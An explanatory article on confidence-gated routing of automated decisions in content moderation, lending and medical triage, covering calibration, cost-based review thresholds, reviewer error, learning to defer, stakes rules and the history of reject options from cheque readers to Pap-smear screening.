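# Confidence-gated routing of automated decisions in content moderation, lending and triage

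## What is a confidence gate, and where did the idea come from?

A confidence gate is a rule that lets an automated system act alone when its confidence score passes a threshold, and otherwise sends the case elsewhere. The score is the model's numerical estimate of how likely its decision is to be right. Social media platforms use confidence gates to moderate posts, lenders use them on credit applications, and hospitals and medical laboratories use them to sort patients and test results. These organisations usually have more cases than their staff can read, and most are easy.

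The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* gives typical figures. A system might act on its own above 95% confidence, send the case for extra validation or human review between 70% and 95%, and use close oversight or a cautious default below 70%.

Here are three invented cases. Someone uploads a post, and the platform's model estimates a 0.97 probability that it is harmful. The software removes it immediately, without a moderator reading it. Someone applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank's model estimates a 0.30 probability of default. That is too high for automatic approval and too low for automatic refusal, so an underwriter, an employee who assesses applications, reviews the file. A patient comes to an emergency department with a sore wrist. The triage model estimates a 0.01 probability of an urgent condition, and the patient joins the ordinary queue with no further check.

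All three cases went through the same routing process, but each had a different outcome: act, review or let pass. Acting means removing the post, refusing the loan or moving the patient to the front of the queue. Letting a case pass means leaving the post up, granting the loan or leaving the patient to wait. Sending a case from the automated route to a person or a stronger model is called escalation.

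*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Murić and Minton, 2026) expresses routing as a rule with two thresholds. Let *p* be the model's estimate of the probability that a case is harmful, bad or urgent. If *p* is below the lower threshold, the system lets the case pass. If *p* reaches the upper threshold, the system acts. Otherwise, the case falls in the review band. The rule has two thresholds because the system can be confident in either decision. For example, an estimate of 0.97 means a confidence score of 0.97 in removing a post, while an estimate of 0.01 means a confidence score of 0.99 in leaving it alone.

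### A thousand posts

The rest of the vocabulary is easiest to learn on numbers. Suppose a platform runs 1,000 posts through a gate with thresholds at 0.05 and 0.90, and suppose that somebody later establishes the truth about every one of them. (The figures are made up, and real operators rarely have the last two columns.)

| Route | Estimated probability of harm | Average estimate | Posts | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
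|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act (remove) | 0.90 or more | 0.95 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Review | 0.05 up to 0.90 | 0.25 | 140 | 35 | 105 |
| Let pass | below 0.05 | 0.01 | 800 | 8 | 792 |
| All | | 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are truly harmful, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. *Coverage* is the share that the system decides without review, here 860 posts, or 86%. The three harmless posts it removed are *false alarms*, and the eight harmful ones it left up are *missed cases*. In lending, a missed case is a bad loan judged sound, and in triage it is an urgent patient judged non-urgent. *Selective error* is the error rate among the cases decided without review, 11 out of 860, or 1.3%. *Precision* is the share of cases the system acted against that were truly harmful, 57 out of 60, or 95%.

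The eight missed posts are 8% of all the harmful ones, even though the selective error is only 1.3%. A low error rate is easy to achieve when harm is rare. If 1% of posts are harmful, a system that approved every post would have an error rate of only 1% at full coverage, but it would catch no harmful posts.

Precision also depends on prevalence. Suppose the same 100 harmful posts are among 9,900 harmless ones instead of 900, and the model removes the same share of each kind as before. It still removes 57 harmful posts, but it now removes 33 harmless ones instead of 3, so precision drops from 95% to 63%.

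Without reviewers for the 140 posts in the review band, the platform would have to pick a single cut-off, say 0.50. Suppose 30 of those posts score above it (18 of them harmful) and 110 score below it (17 harmful). The platform would then remove 12 more harmless posts and leave up 17 more harmful ones, raising total errors from 11 to 40. The 140 reviews therefore prevent 29 errors, provided the reviewers are always right. The machine would have been right on the other 111 posts.

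### Ranking and probability

The gate in this example works because the score has two properties, and a score can easily have one without the other.

A confidence score has to rank wrong decisions below right ones, or review effort goes to the wrong cases. The ranking in the example is good, because 29 of the 40 errors that a single cut-off would make fall in a band holding 14% of the posts. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states the requirement exactly. Selective accuracy is the accuracy among cases at or above a confidence threshold, or one minus the selective error. Raising the threshold never lowers selective accuracy if, and only if, no band of scores is right more often than the cases above it. Where such a band exists, a stricter gate removes good decisions and keeps worse ones. Doku admits that this condition is close to saying that confidence must mean what it should.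 It is harder to establish whether real scores meet it.

The score also has to be *calibrated*, meaning that decisions scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The example is calibrated in each row. The removals have an average confidence of 0.95, and 95% of them are right. The decisions to leave posts up have an average confidence of 0.99, and 99% of them are right.

A model can have one of these properties without the other. If it gives every post an estimate of 0.10, it is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the posts are harmful, but it is useless because all 1,000 land in the review band. Another model might rank the posts correctly but overestimate the risk of the 30 that belong between 0.50 and 0.90, placing them all above 0.90. The system would then remove 90 posts, 15 of them harmless, and precision would fall to 83%. The 0.90 threshold works as intended only if an estimate of 0.90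 corresponds to a 90% chance that a post is harmful.

Most credit scores rank borrowers by risk but do not by themselves give the likelihood of default, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the manual that the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) writes for bank examiners. The ranking generally carries over from one bank to another, but the odds of default at a given score vary between banks and portfolios, so each lender has to work out its own conversion from score to default rate.

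Calibrated probabilities also let the operator calculate its expected errors before anyone checks a case. Murić and Minton add up 1 − *p* over the cases the system acts on to get the expected false alarms, and *p* over the cases it lets pass to get the expected missed cases. For the thousand posts, that gives 3 expected false alarms (60 × 0.05) and 8 expected missed cases (800 × 0.01). Their framework assumes perfect calibration and reviewers who never err. Both assumptions are optimistic, and much of the evidence on real gates concerns one or the other.

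### Cheques, scorecards and smear slides

An early mathematical treatment of the idea came from work on machines that read cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for recognising characters on business documents, such as numerals printed in magnetic ink. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted that paper and its 1970 sequel. A read head turned each printed character into an electrical signal, which the machine compared with the signals that clean characters would produce. The match was never exact because of worn print and electrical noise, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. In a simple version, the machine rejects a character when the second-best match is too close to the best. In the optimum version, it rejects when even the most probable character is not probable enough, and the cut-off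 depends on how bad a misreading is relative to a reject.

By 1970 Chow was at IBM, and the second paper dealt with the drawbacks of rejection. A rejected character had to be scanned again or inspected by a person. Chow observed that the trade between errors and rejects is "seldom one for one", because some of the rejected characters would have been read correctly, just as most of the 140 posts above would have been. Removing each further error also takes more rejects as the confidence threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.90, the cases right at the edge have a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, so it takes about ten more rejects to remove one more error, compared with about a hundred at 0.99.

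Chow also saw that an engineer could calculate the error rate from the rejection curve alone, which shows the share of characters rejected at each threshold, without paying people to look for misread characters. Like the earlier sum that gave 3 plus 8, this calculation depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

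Consumer lenders built their own version on a cruder device, the scorecard, which awards points for facts about an applicant, such as time in the current job, and adds them up. *What lenders see*, a history of the Fair Isaac scorecard, dates that scorecard to the late 1950s. In the simplest system, the lender grants credit above a single cut-off score and refuses it below. But some banks, according to the FDIC manual, set a cut-off band, a range of scores in which an applicant gets additional judgmental review. Lenders commonly call this outcome "refer". The manual also describes a way to select applicants for review without a middle range of scores. The bank computes two scores, often one from the application and one from the credit bureau, each with its own cut-off. It accepts applicants who pass both and rejects those who fail both. Applicants who pass only one form a grey area, and the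 bank studies past loss rates there before deciding which combinations to approve.

Medical laboratories arrived at the same kind of routing without using probabilities. Traditionally, a specialist checks each result for signs of error before it goes to a doctor. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* lists what the specialist considers, including the patient's age and diagnosis, the time of sampling, warnings from the analyser, and "delta checks", which compare a result with the same patient's earlier ones. In autoverification, software does the checking. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* defines it as the automated release of results to patients' records under rules that the laboratory's medical staff have established, documented and tested. That study gives fatigue as one reason for automating, since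 technologists make mistakes when they must judge many reports quickly.

The gate here is a long list of conditions. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, issued for Croatian laboratories, require automatic release to stop if a result fails any criterion in the algorithm. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes a system with 25,487 rules that assesses 250,000 report forms a day and issues about 80,000 reports automatically. Coverage and selective error apply to this system as they do to any gate, but calibration does not, because each result either meets the rules or fails them and the output is not a probability.

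One bold early confidence gate was in cervical cancer screening. A Pap smear is a slide of cells that a technician searches under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. Perhaps 96% of slides are normal, according to *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears*. By the 1990s two machines, PAPNET and AutoPap, could scan slides for abnormal cells. At first US regulators allowed them only as a second check. As of December 1997, laboratories could use them only on smears that a person had already read as negative, according to CDC's *Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*.

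Within months, on 5 May 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved AutoPap for initial screening. Under the approval entry, FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), the device can identify up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review, and it also picks out at least 15% for a second manual review. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that the evidence was a prospective study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which AutoPap missed fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms than existing practice.

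*The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009) describes how the machine sorts slides. Each slide gets a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of a significant abnormality. The laboratory can report the lowest-scoring slides, up to a quarter of the total, as negative and archive them without human review. The rest go to a technician, ranked by score. Slides that the machine cannot handle are routed separately, and *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors* lists "process review" and "rerun" as output categories for them.

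This gate had only a lower threshold. AutoPap could let a slide pass, but it could not diagnose cancer by itself. The FDA also limited its coverage. Of 1,000 slides at 96% normal, 40 are abnormal, and a laboratory that archived 250 at random would miss about ten of them. The machine is useful to the extent that it misses fewer than ten. Even if it misses none, technicians still read at least 710 normal slides, so the regulator gave up a good deal of possible saving in return for safety. The approval also excluded slides that the laboratory had designated "high risk". That is an early *stakes rule*, which fixes the route by how serious an error would be and ignores the confidence score.

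### Language models in the gate

Later research changed where the score comes from and who receives the difficult cases. Murić and Minton credit Geifman and El-Yaniv with showing that the probability a neural network assigns to its own answer can be used to measure uncertainty, which meant that many existing classifiers already produced a confidence score. Another approach, learning to defer, jointly trains a system to make predictions and to decide which cases to hand over. Doku traces it to papers from 2018 and 2020. These cases usually go to a human expert, whose own performance is taken into account, so a doubtful case stays with the machine if the expert would probably do worse.

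A language model now often does the first reading. A platform can give it the written policy and a post, and the model returns a decision. The confidence score may be the probability the model assigned to its answer, or a number it writes when prompted to rate its confidence. Cases that score below the threshold go to a larger, more expensive model, which needs its own confidence score and threshold. A person sees only the cases that fall below the second threshold too. Coverage then needs careful handling, because a post settled by the second model has been reviewed, but not by a person.

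## Where should the thresholds be set?

The thresholds of 0.05 and 0.90 used to sort the thousand posts were arbitrary. An operator that can quantify the harm from each kind of mistake can instead calculate its thresholds with a little algebra.

### Three costs

Let *p* again be the estimated probability that a case is bad (a word that from here on covers harmful posts and urgent patients too), and suppose that it is calibrated. Let *M* be the cost of a missed case, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *r* the cost of one review. Right decisions cost nothing, and for now the reviewers are always right. Each route then has an expected cost:

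- Letting the case pass costs *pM*.
- Acting costs (1 − *p*)*F*.
- Review costs *r*, whatever the value of *p*.

The operator should choose the route with the lowest expected loss. Passing has a lower expected loss than review when *p* is below *r*/*M*, and acting does when *p* is above 1 − *r*/*F*. Review has the lowest expected loss in between.

If a review costs 1 unit (*r* = 1), a missed case costs 50 and a false alarm costs 10, the lower threshold is 1/50, or 0.02, and the upper is 1 − 1/10, or 0.90. At an estimate of 0.02, one case in fifty is bad, so reviewing fifty cases costs 50 and prevents one miss that would have cost 50. Below that estimate, reviews cost more than they save.

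If review costs too much, the review band disappears. An operator with no reviewers would switch from passing to acting at *p* = *F*/(*M* + *F*), where the two have the same expected cost. In this example, that point is 1/6, or about 0.17. The expected cost of an automatic decision peaks there at 8.3, so if one review costs more than that, no case is worth reviewing and a single cut-off at 0.17 is best. In general, the band exists only when the review cost *r* is less than *MF*/(*M* + *F*).

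*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule for any number of classes and for unequal losses, which is to reject whenever the best available answer has a greater expected loss than rejecting. Chow's rule for character readers is the special case in which all errors have the same loss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*, the machine passes the case when the probability that it is positive is below *c*, acts when that probability is above 1 − *c*, and rejects in between. The rejection band exists only if *c* is less than 0.5.

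Chow's rule needs less from the score than full calibration. With *c* at 0.2, a post at 0.88 and a post at 0.96 get the same treatment, because both are above 0.80. The probabilities have to be right near the thresholds, and elsewhere they only have to fall on the correct side. (An operator that wants to forecast its errors by adding up probabilities still needs them to be right everywhere.)

### When reviewers make mistakes

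Now suppose the reviewer misses a share *m* of the bad cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones. The expected cost of a review rises from *r* to *r* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF*. Setting that equal to the cost of passing, and then to the cost of acting, gives the new thresholds:

Lower threshold = (*r* + *fF*) / ((1 − *m*)*M* + *fF*)

Upper threshold = 1 − (*r* + *mM*) / ((1 − *f*)*F* + *mM*)

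Medicine has had these formulas for decades, with a diagnostic test in place of the reviewer. Pauker and Kassirer derived a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the first, treats without testing if it is above the second, and tests if it is in between. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, restate the formulas and trace part of the reasoning back to an 1884 paper on tornado forecasts.

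If the costs stay the same but the reviewer misses 20% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, the band narrows from 0.02–0.90 to about 0.05–0.42. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the misses. The misses alone would narrow the band to 0.025–0.45, and the false alarms alone would narrow it to 0.04–0.89.

Automatically removing a post with a score of 0.90 has an expected loss of 1, because there is a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm, which has a loss of 10. Sending the post to the reviewer has an expected loss of 10.1, about ten times as much: 1 for the review, 9 for the chance that the post is harmful and the reviewer clears it, and 0.1 for the chance of a false alarm. Almost every post with this score is harmful, so the reviewer has few wrongful removals to prevent and many chances to restore a harmful post by mistake.

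Of 100 posts with an estimated 0.90 probability of being harmful, 90 are harmful and the reviewer clears 18 of them. Ten are harmless and the reviewer clears nine. So 18 of the 27 cleared posts, or two thirds, are harmful. That is far above 0.17, the point at which automatic removal becomes better than leaving a post up, so the operator should remove the cleared posts too, and the review serves no purpose. Above an estimate of about 0.47, the reviewer's verdict can never justify changing the decision. Including the cost of the review lowers the threshold for skipping it to 0.42.

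Accuracy is a poor guide here because it counts all mistakes equally. Of the thousand posts, 30 scored between 0.50 and 0.90, and 18 of those were harmful. If the model removes all 30, it makes 12 mistakes, while the reviewer would make about five. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that review raises accuracy on a group of cases exactly when the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that group, and here the reviewer is right 84% of the time and the model 60%. But most of the reviewer's mistakes are misses, which cost 50 each. Reviewing the 30 posts costs 222 on average, and removing them all costs 120.

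An operator could also ask its reviewers to remove posts when in doubt, because a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose this cuts the miss rate to 5% and raises the false alarm rate to 25%. The band then runs from 0.07 to 0.65, much wider than before, although the two error rates still add up to 30%.

Before its own cost is subtracted, review can save at most (1 − *m* − *f*) times *MF*/(*M* + *F*), which here is 0.7 × 8.3, or 5.8. If the reviewer's two error rates, *m* and *f*, add up to 1, the reviewer does no better than chance, and review saves nothing even if it is free.

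*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues, 2013) reports a real case in which the band vanished. It uses data on 5,220 patients in Burkina Faso to estimate what a rapid malaria test is worth for people with fever. For children under five in the rainy season, the test was worth at most €0.44 but cost €0.71. Malaria caused 63% of these fevers, so treating every child without a test came out best in the analysis, although international guidelines called for testing first. In the dry season the test was worth up to €0.85 for a child, but the band ran only from 1.0% to 2.8%, and the probability of malaria was just above it, at 3.2%. These figures value a death averted at €3,150, and a different value would move the thresholds.

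The formulas assume that *m* and *f* are the same at every score. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to err on good cases and bad ones. But reviewers may miss more harmful posts at low scores. The harm in these posts is often hard to see, perhaps because they use coded language, and a person may miss it for the same reason the model did. If the reviewer misses half of the harmful posts near the lower threshold, that threshold should rise from 0.05 to 0.08. If the error rates vary enough, the cases worth reviewing may not form a single band of scores.

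### A post, a loan and a patient

The table applies the same formulas to invented costs for three kinds of case, with each cost given as a multiple of the cost of one review. The fallible reviewer again misses 20% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones.

| Case | Missed case (*M*) | False alarm (*F*) | Cut-off with no review | Band, perfect reviewer | Band, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
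| Worked example | 50 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.02 to 0.90 | 0.05 to 0.42 |
| Insulting post | 4 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.83 | 0.42 to 0.71 |
| £10,000 loan | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.90 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Emergency patient | 2,000 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.0005 to 0.95 | 0.002 to 0.04 |

Wrongly removing an insulting post is worse than wrongly leaving one up, though neither mistake is very serious, so the platform should leave most doubtful posts of this kind up.

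The loan figures assume that a default loses the bank £6,000, refusing a sound borrower forgoes £600 of profit, and an underwriter's review costs £60. With a fallible underwriter, the bank should refuse an applicant with a 0.30 probability of default outright. For a £500 loan with a £300 loss on default and a £30 profit, even a perfect review would save at most £27, less than the £60 it costs. The bank should therefore review no one and use a single cut-off at a default probability of 0.09. These calculations count only the bank's money, and *F* excludes the cost to a sound borrower of being refused unless someone adds it.

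In the patient's case, a miss is so harmful that the whole band lies close to zero. In the earlier example, the patient with a sore wrist and a 0.01 probability of an urgent condition went straight to the ordinary queue, but with these thresholds a nurse should look at the wrist. The upper threshold of 0.04 is less plausible, because moving everyone above 4% to the front would soon fill the front of the queue, and each further false alarm would then delay someone who was truly urgent. The formulas treat *F* as constant, but in a crowded emergency department it rises as false alarms accumulate.

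It is also hard to agree on *M* and *F*. One check is to work backwards from the threshold people already use. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a doctor who treats anyone with at least a 5% risk of disease. That doctor implicitly counts a missed disease as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, since 0.95/0.05 is 19.

de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed studies that compared clinicians' own thresholds for treating tuberculosis with calculated ones. In Rwanda, 28 health professionals put theirs at 52.5%, which implies that leaving tuberculosis untreated is slightly less bad than treating someone who doesn't have it. The calculated thresholds were between 2.7% and 11.9%. Among 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the gap was between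 25% and a calculated 2.0% to 5.9%. Part of the explanation seems to be that clinicians count a death caused by unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from a disease they left alone. The formula can include that preference, but somebody has to decide whether it should.

The harm done by each kind of error also differs between patients. In a study that presented clinicians with hypothetical patients who had HIV and possible tuberculosis, the threshold for treatment was 3.4% for an unstable inpatient and 79.6% for a stable one. A gate that uses the same pair of thresholds for everybody can't account for differences this large.

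### Would the person do better on this case?

Earlier training methods gave a model a fixed penalty for each case it handed to a reviewer, which assumed that the reviewer was equally good on every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that penalty with the loss from the reviewer's actual decision on the case, a method called learning to defer. They also proved that learning to defer reduces to the earlier method if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case.

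A model may be bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should keep those patients despite its low confidence. Two thresholds on a confidence score cannot achieve this, because patients with the same score always take the same route. The routing rule must also use other facts about the case.

Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using a second model to simulate the person. They gave the simulated person extra information but reversed 30% of its decisions on one group (younger defendants or male patients). The system learned to defer less often on that group and more often on the rest. On the defendants' records, the simulated person was less accurate overall than the first model, but the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone.

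*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the ideal rule for when all errors are equally serious and review is free, which is to defer a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. The simplest way to apply this rule is to train one model on the task and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag objected that it is wasteful to train the first model on cases the expert will handle anyway. They instead trained a single network with "defer" as one more possible answer.

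The joint method's advantage over comparing confidence scores depended on the task and the amount of training data. With only 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, the joint method classified 70.1% of images correctly, against 62.3% for comparing confidence scores. With the full training set, the gap averaged about one point. In a test using real people's labels, a typical annotator was right 95.2% of the time. The joint method reached 96.3%, while comparing confidence scores reached 95.1%, no better than sending every image to the annotator. When the task was to sort 24,783 tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither with the help of a simulated moderator, the joint method scored 92.9% and comparing confidence scores 92.4%.

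For a platform or a bank with plenty of data, the extra training may not add much to a careful comparison of confidence scores. Both methods need examples of the expert's decisions on cases where the truth is known, but once a gate is in use, the expert decides only the cases it sends to review. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) points out that such methods are also limited because they take as given the costs, the expert, and how the expert and the model work together.

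### A fixed number of reviews

The analysis so far assumes that the operator can buy as many reviews as the costs justify, but the number of reviewers is often fixed, at least for the week. Murić and Minton start from a review budget, the largest number of cases that people can look at, and search for the pair of thresholds that performs best within it. If the aim is to make the fewest errors, the value of a review is the probability that the machine would have been wrong, so reviewers should see the cases with scores nearest 0.50.

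When a miss and a false alarm have unequal costs, review is most valuable at a probability other than 0.50. If a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 10, a perfect review saves the most at 0.17, where it is worth 7.3 after its own cost, compared with 4 at 0.50. An operator with a limited review budget can still use the cost formulas by raising *r*, the cost of a review, until the band holds only as many cases as the reviewers can handle. The higher *r* represents the value of the other reviews that each review displaces.

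Murić and Minton ran simulations to measure how much each extra review improves performance. They drew 10,000 scores at a time and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. Most of the scores were near 0 or 1, a pattern they had seen in their own record-matching software. They measured performance by the F1 score (unrelated to *F*), which combines precision with the share of bad cases caught. When reviewers saw 20% of the cases, the best pair reached an F1 of about 0.93. Their score distribution implies an F1 of about 0.88 with no review, so reviewing that 20% added about five points. Further reviews added less and less, because the most doubtful cases had already gone to a person. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* proves that costs follow the same pattern. If the operator reviews cases in the best order, no review reduces the total cost by more than the one before.

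Murić and Minton also found that a model with mostly high scores reached a good F1 with much less review than a model with mostly low scores. They attribute this to greater confidence, but the two sets of scores are mirror images, so the models are equally confident and make equally many errors. The difference arises because F1 doesn't count harmless cases that the system correctly lets pass, so it is lower when bad cases are rare, even with the same number of errors. Bad cases are usually rare in moderation, lending and triage, so F1 is a doubtful basis for setting a review budget.

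The simulations also assume perfect reviewers, so more review never does harm. With the fallible reviewer in the worked example, extending review above 0.42 raises the total cost.

Some operators will not be able to agree on *M* and *F*. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, offers an alternative in which the operator sets a reliability target, measures the whole system with the reviewers' mistakes included, and picks the cheapest form of oversight that meets the target.

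### Round numbers

Product guides mostly recommend round numbers. Nyckel's *Tuning Confidence Thresholds*, a guide for users of a machine-learning service, suggests acting automatically at a confidence of 0.95 for medical triage, 0.90 for content moderation and financial routing, and 0.75 for tagging products. It bases these figures on how serious a wrong prediction would be, and advises users to start conservatively, look at the distribution of their own scores and adjust. This is a reasonable way to choose a first threshold for sorting product photographs.

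In triage, a single confidence figure is a problem because it sets both thresholds. A confidence of 0.95 means acting when *p* is at least 0.95 and letting the case pass when *p* is 0.05 or less. Under the formulas for a perfect reviewer, those thresholds are right only if a missed case and a false alarm each cost as much as 20 reviews. Missing a heart attack would then be as bad as moving one healthy person up the queue, and no worse than 20 quick checks by a nurse. With the patient costs in the table, 0.95 is the correct upper threshold for a perfect reviewer, but the lower one should be 0.0005. With a lower threshold of 0.05, a patient with a 4% chance of an urgent condition would join the ordinary queue unchecked, at an expected cost of 80 reviews.

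Nyckel's sample code has a second threshold, at 0.60, below which the software treats the input as uncertain and does not queue it for ordinary review. This threshold is meant for inputs that fit none of the labels, such as a photograph of a receipt sent to a model that sorts shoes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls rejecting such inputs novelty rejection and distinguishes it from ambiguity rejection, where the input is familiar but the answer is unclear. The cost formulas deal only with ambiguity and assume that *p* is accurate, which may not be justified for an input unlike anything in the training data.

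Starting with a high threshold for automatic action is also less safe than it sounds. It sends more cases to people, which helps only if their mistakes do less harm than the machine's. In the worked example, an operator that chose 0.90 over 0.42 to be cautious would send more posts to reviewers, who would put harmful ones back up.

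## When do the stakes, or the law, override the score?

A stakes rule is useful because it still works when the score is wrong. The threshold formulas also account for the seriousness of an error, but they depend on the score being right.

For the emergency patient with a perfect reviewer, the lower threshold was 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. To be 95% confident that patients below it have a lower risk than that, a hospital would have to follow about 6,000 of them and find no urgent condition in any. Even then, the model's input could omit a symptom the patient forgot to mention or include a mistyped blood pressure.

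An operator can allow for such failures by putting a floor under the estimate. Suppose a bank thinks that 1 in 2,000 of its cleanest-looking applications hides a problem, such as a forged payslip, that will end in default. It should then never use a default probability below that. If a review costs £60, every loan on which a default would lose more than £120,000 is worth reviewing, however good its score. At the loss rate used earlier (£6,000 on a £10,000 loan), this covers every loan above £200,000. In general, with a floor of *ε*, the operator should review every case in which *M* is greater than *r*/*ε*. The same reasoning limits confidence in acting. If the system is wrong at least a share *ε* of the time even at its most confident, no score justifies automatic action when *F* is greater than *r*/*ε*.

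This again assumes a perfect reviewer, and here the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose an underwriter misses 20% of bad loans and refuses 10% of sound ones. On a £200,000 loan with a clean score, the review prevents an average of £48 in losses but forgoes about £1,200 in profit, because a sound loan of that size earns £12,000. A stakes rule therefore works best when the reviewer has a narrow job, such as checking the payslips, and rarely overturns a decision for any other reason.

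### Limits, red flags and lists

US banking regulators set a loan-size limit of this kind. Since 2019, they have required a state-licensed or certified appraiser to value the property behind a home loan above $400,000, except for loans that federal housing agencies back or buy. For smaller loans, the bank can use a less formal evaluation, which may draw on an automated valuation. The appraiser has the kind of narrow job described above.

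In medicine, a red flag is a single finding that calls for attention whatever the overall score. Nurses in NHS hospitals use the Royal College of Physicians' National Early Warning Score, which gives points for abnormal vital signs. A total of 5 triggers an urgent response. But 3 points on any single measure triggers an urgent review even if everything else is normal, and new confusion alone scores 3.

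Other rules depend on who the case concerns. Meta's cross-check programme lists accounts, many belonging to celebrities, politicians and large businesses, whose posts get extra human review before the company removes them. In terms of the formulas, Meta has decided that wrongly removing these users' posts has a very high *F*. The lists also protect posts that break the rules. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, reported in 2022 that a listed user's post could stay up while it awaited a decision, which took more than five days on average.

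A lender can also automate only the favourable decision. The US Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, has a scorecard called TOTAL that returns either "accept" or "refer". A human underwriter reviews each referred application, and a lender may not refuse anyone solely because of TOTAL's assessment. Like AutoPap's gate, this one has a lower threshold but no upper one.

In the remaining form, the operator acts first and reviews later, which suits actions that it can undo. For example, a bank freezes an account on suspicion of fraud and then investigates. Uber temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on the same grounds, and this practice has since led to one of the largest fines under European data protection law.

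### When waiting does the damage

A high-stakes decision should go to a person when the main danger is a wrongful action, such as refusing a mortgage or closing an account. It should be automated when the main danger is delay, because waiting for a person takes time.

In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch live on Facebook. The company said that it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, and that its software blocked more than 1.2 million of those at upload. No team of moderators could have reviewed that many copies in time. Software can act quickly on material it has been taught to recognise, and for the copies it had a known video to match. But Facebook's automatic detection had missed the original broadcast, and the company acted on it only after the police contacted it. Meta later adopted a policy of concentrating automatic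 enforcement on severe violations, where delay does the most harm, and leaving lesser ones until somebody reports them.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised stroke software that checks brain scans for a suspected blockage of a large blood vessel and alerts a specialist directly, while the usual reading of the scan continues. Having a person approve the alert first would achieve little, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of the specialist's time, roughly as long as the approval would take.

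The cost formulas can include delay if the operator decides what happens to a case while it waits. In the earlier example, a missed harmful post costs 50, a false alarm 10 and a review 1, and the reviewer is perfect. Without delay, the review band ran from 0.02 to 0.90. If the post stays up while it waits, and half of a harmful post's damage happens before a reviewer reaches it, a review costs 1 + 25*p* and the band shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.26. Above 0.26, the platform does better to remove the post at once than to leave it up in the queue.

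The platform could also hide the post until the review. Suppose that hiding a harmless post for that long counts as a loss of 1, a tenth of the loss from removing it for good. The expected loss from review is then 1 + (1 − *p*), and the review band runs from 0.04 to 0.89. Hiding the post first makes review worthwhile again for nearly all of the scores that the delay had ruled out. In general, hiding a post until review is better than leaving it up when *p* exceeds *d*/(*D* + *d*), where *D* is the harm that a harmful post does during the wait and *d* is the harm from hiding a harmless one. In this example, that threshold is just under 0.04.

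The argument depends on *d*, the loss from waiting for review, being small. Hiding a holiday photograph for a day does little harm, but a post about tomorrow's election may be worthless by the time it reappears. For a driver locked out of an account, *d* is the income lost before someone reviews the case, which restoring the account does not recover.

### What the extra reviews buy

A stakes rule sends people many cases that the machine would have got right. Suppose the platform with the thousand posts gave up automatic removal. Its 60 removals would join the 140 posts already in review, a 43% increase in work, and a perfect reviewer would find three false alarms among them. That is 20 reviews for each wrongful removal prevented, so the rule pays for itself only if a wrongful removal does more harm than 20 reviews cost. (A reviewer who misses 20% of harmful posts would also put about 11 of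 them back up.)

*Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores for a single vital signs parameter* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015) used hospital records to compare two rules for calling a doctor. One rule called a doctor when a patient's total score reached 5. The other also called one for a red flag, meaning 3 points on a single vital sign. Adding red flags raised doctors' workload by 40% but increased the number of serious outcomes detected by only 3%, from 2.99 to 3.08 a day. Patients with a total of 3 or 4 that included a red flag were also at significantly lower risk than patients with a total of 5, so in this case the total score was a better guide than the rule meant to override it.

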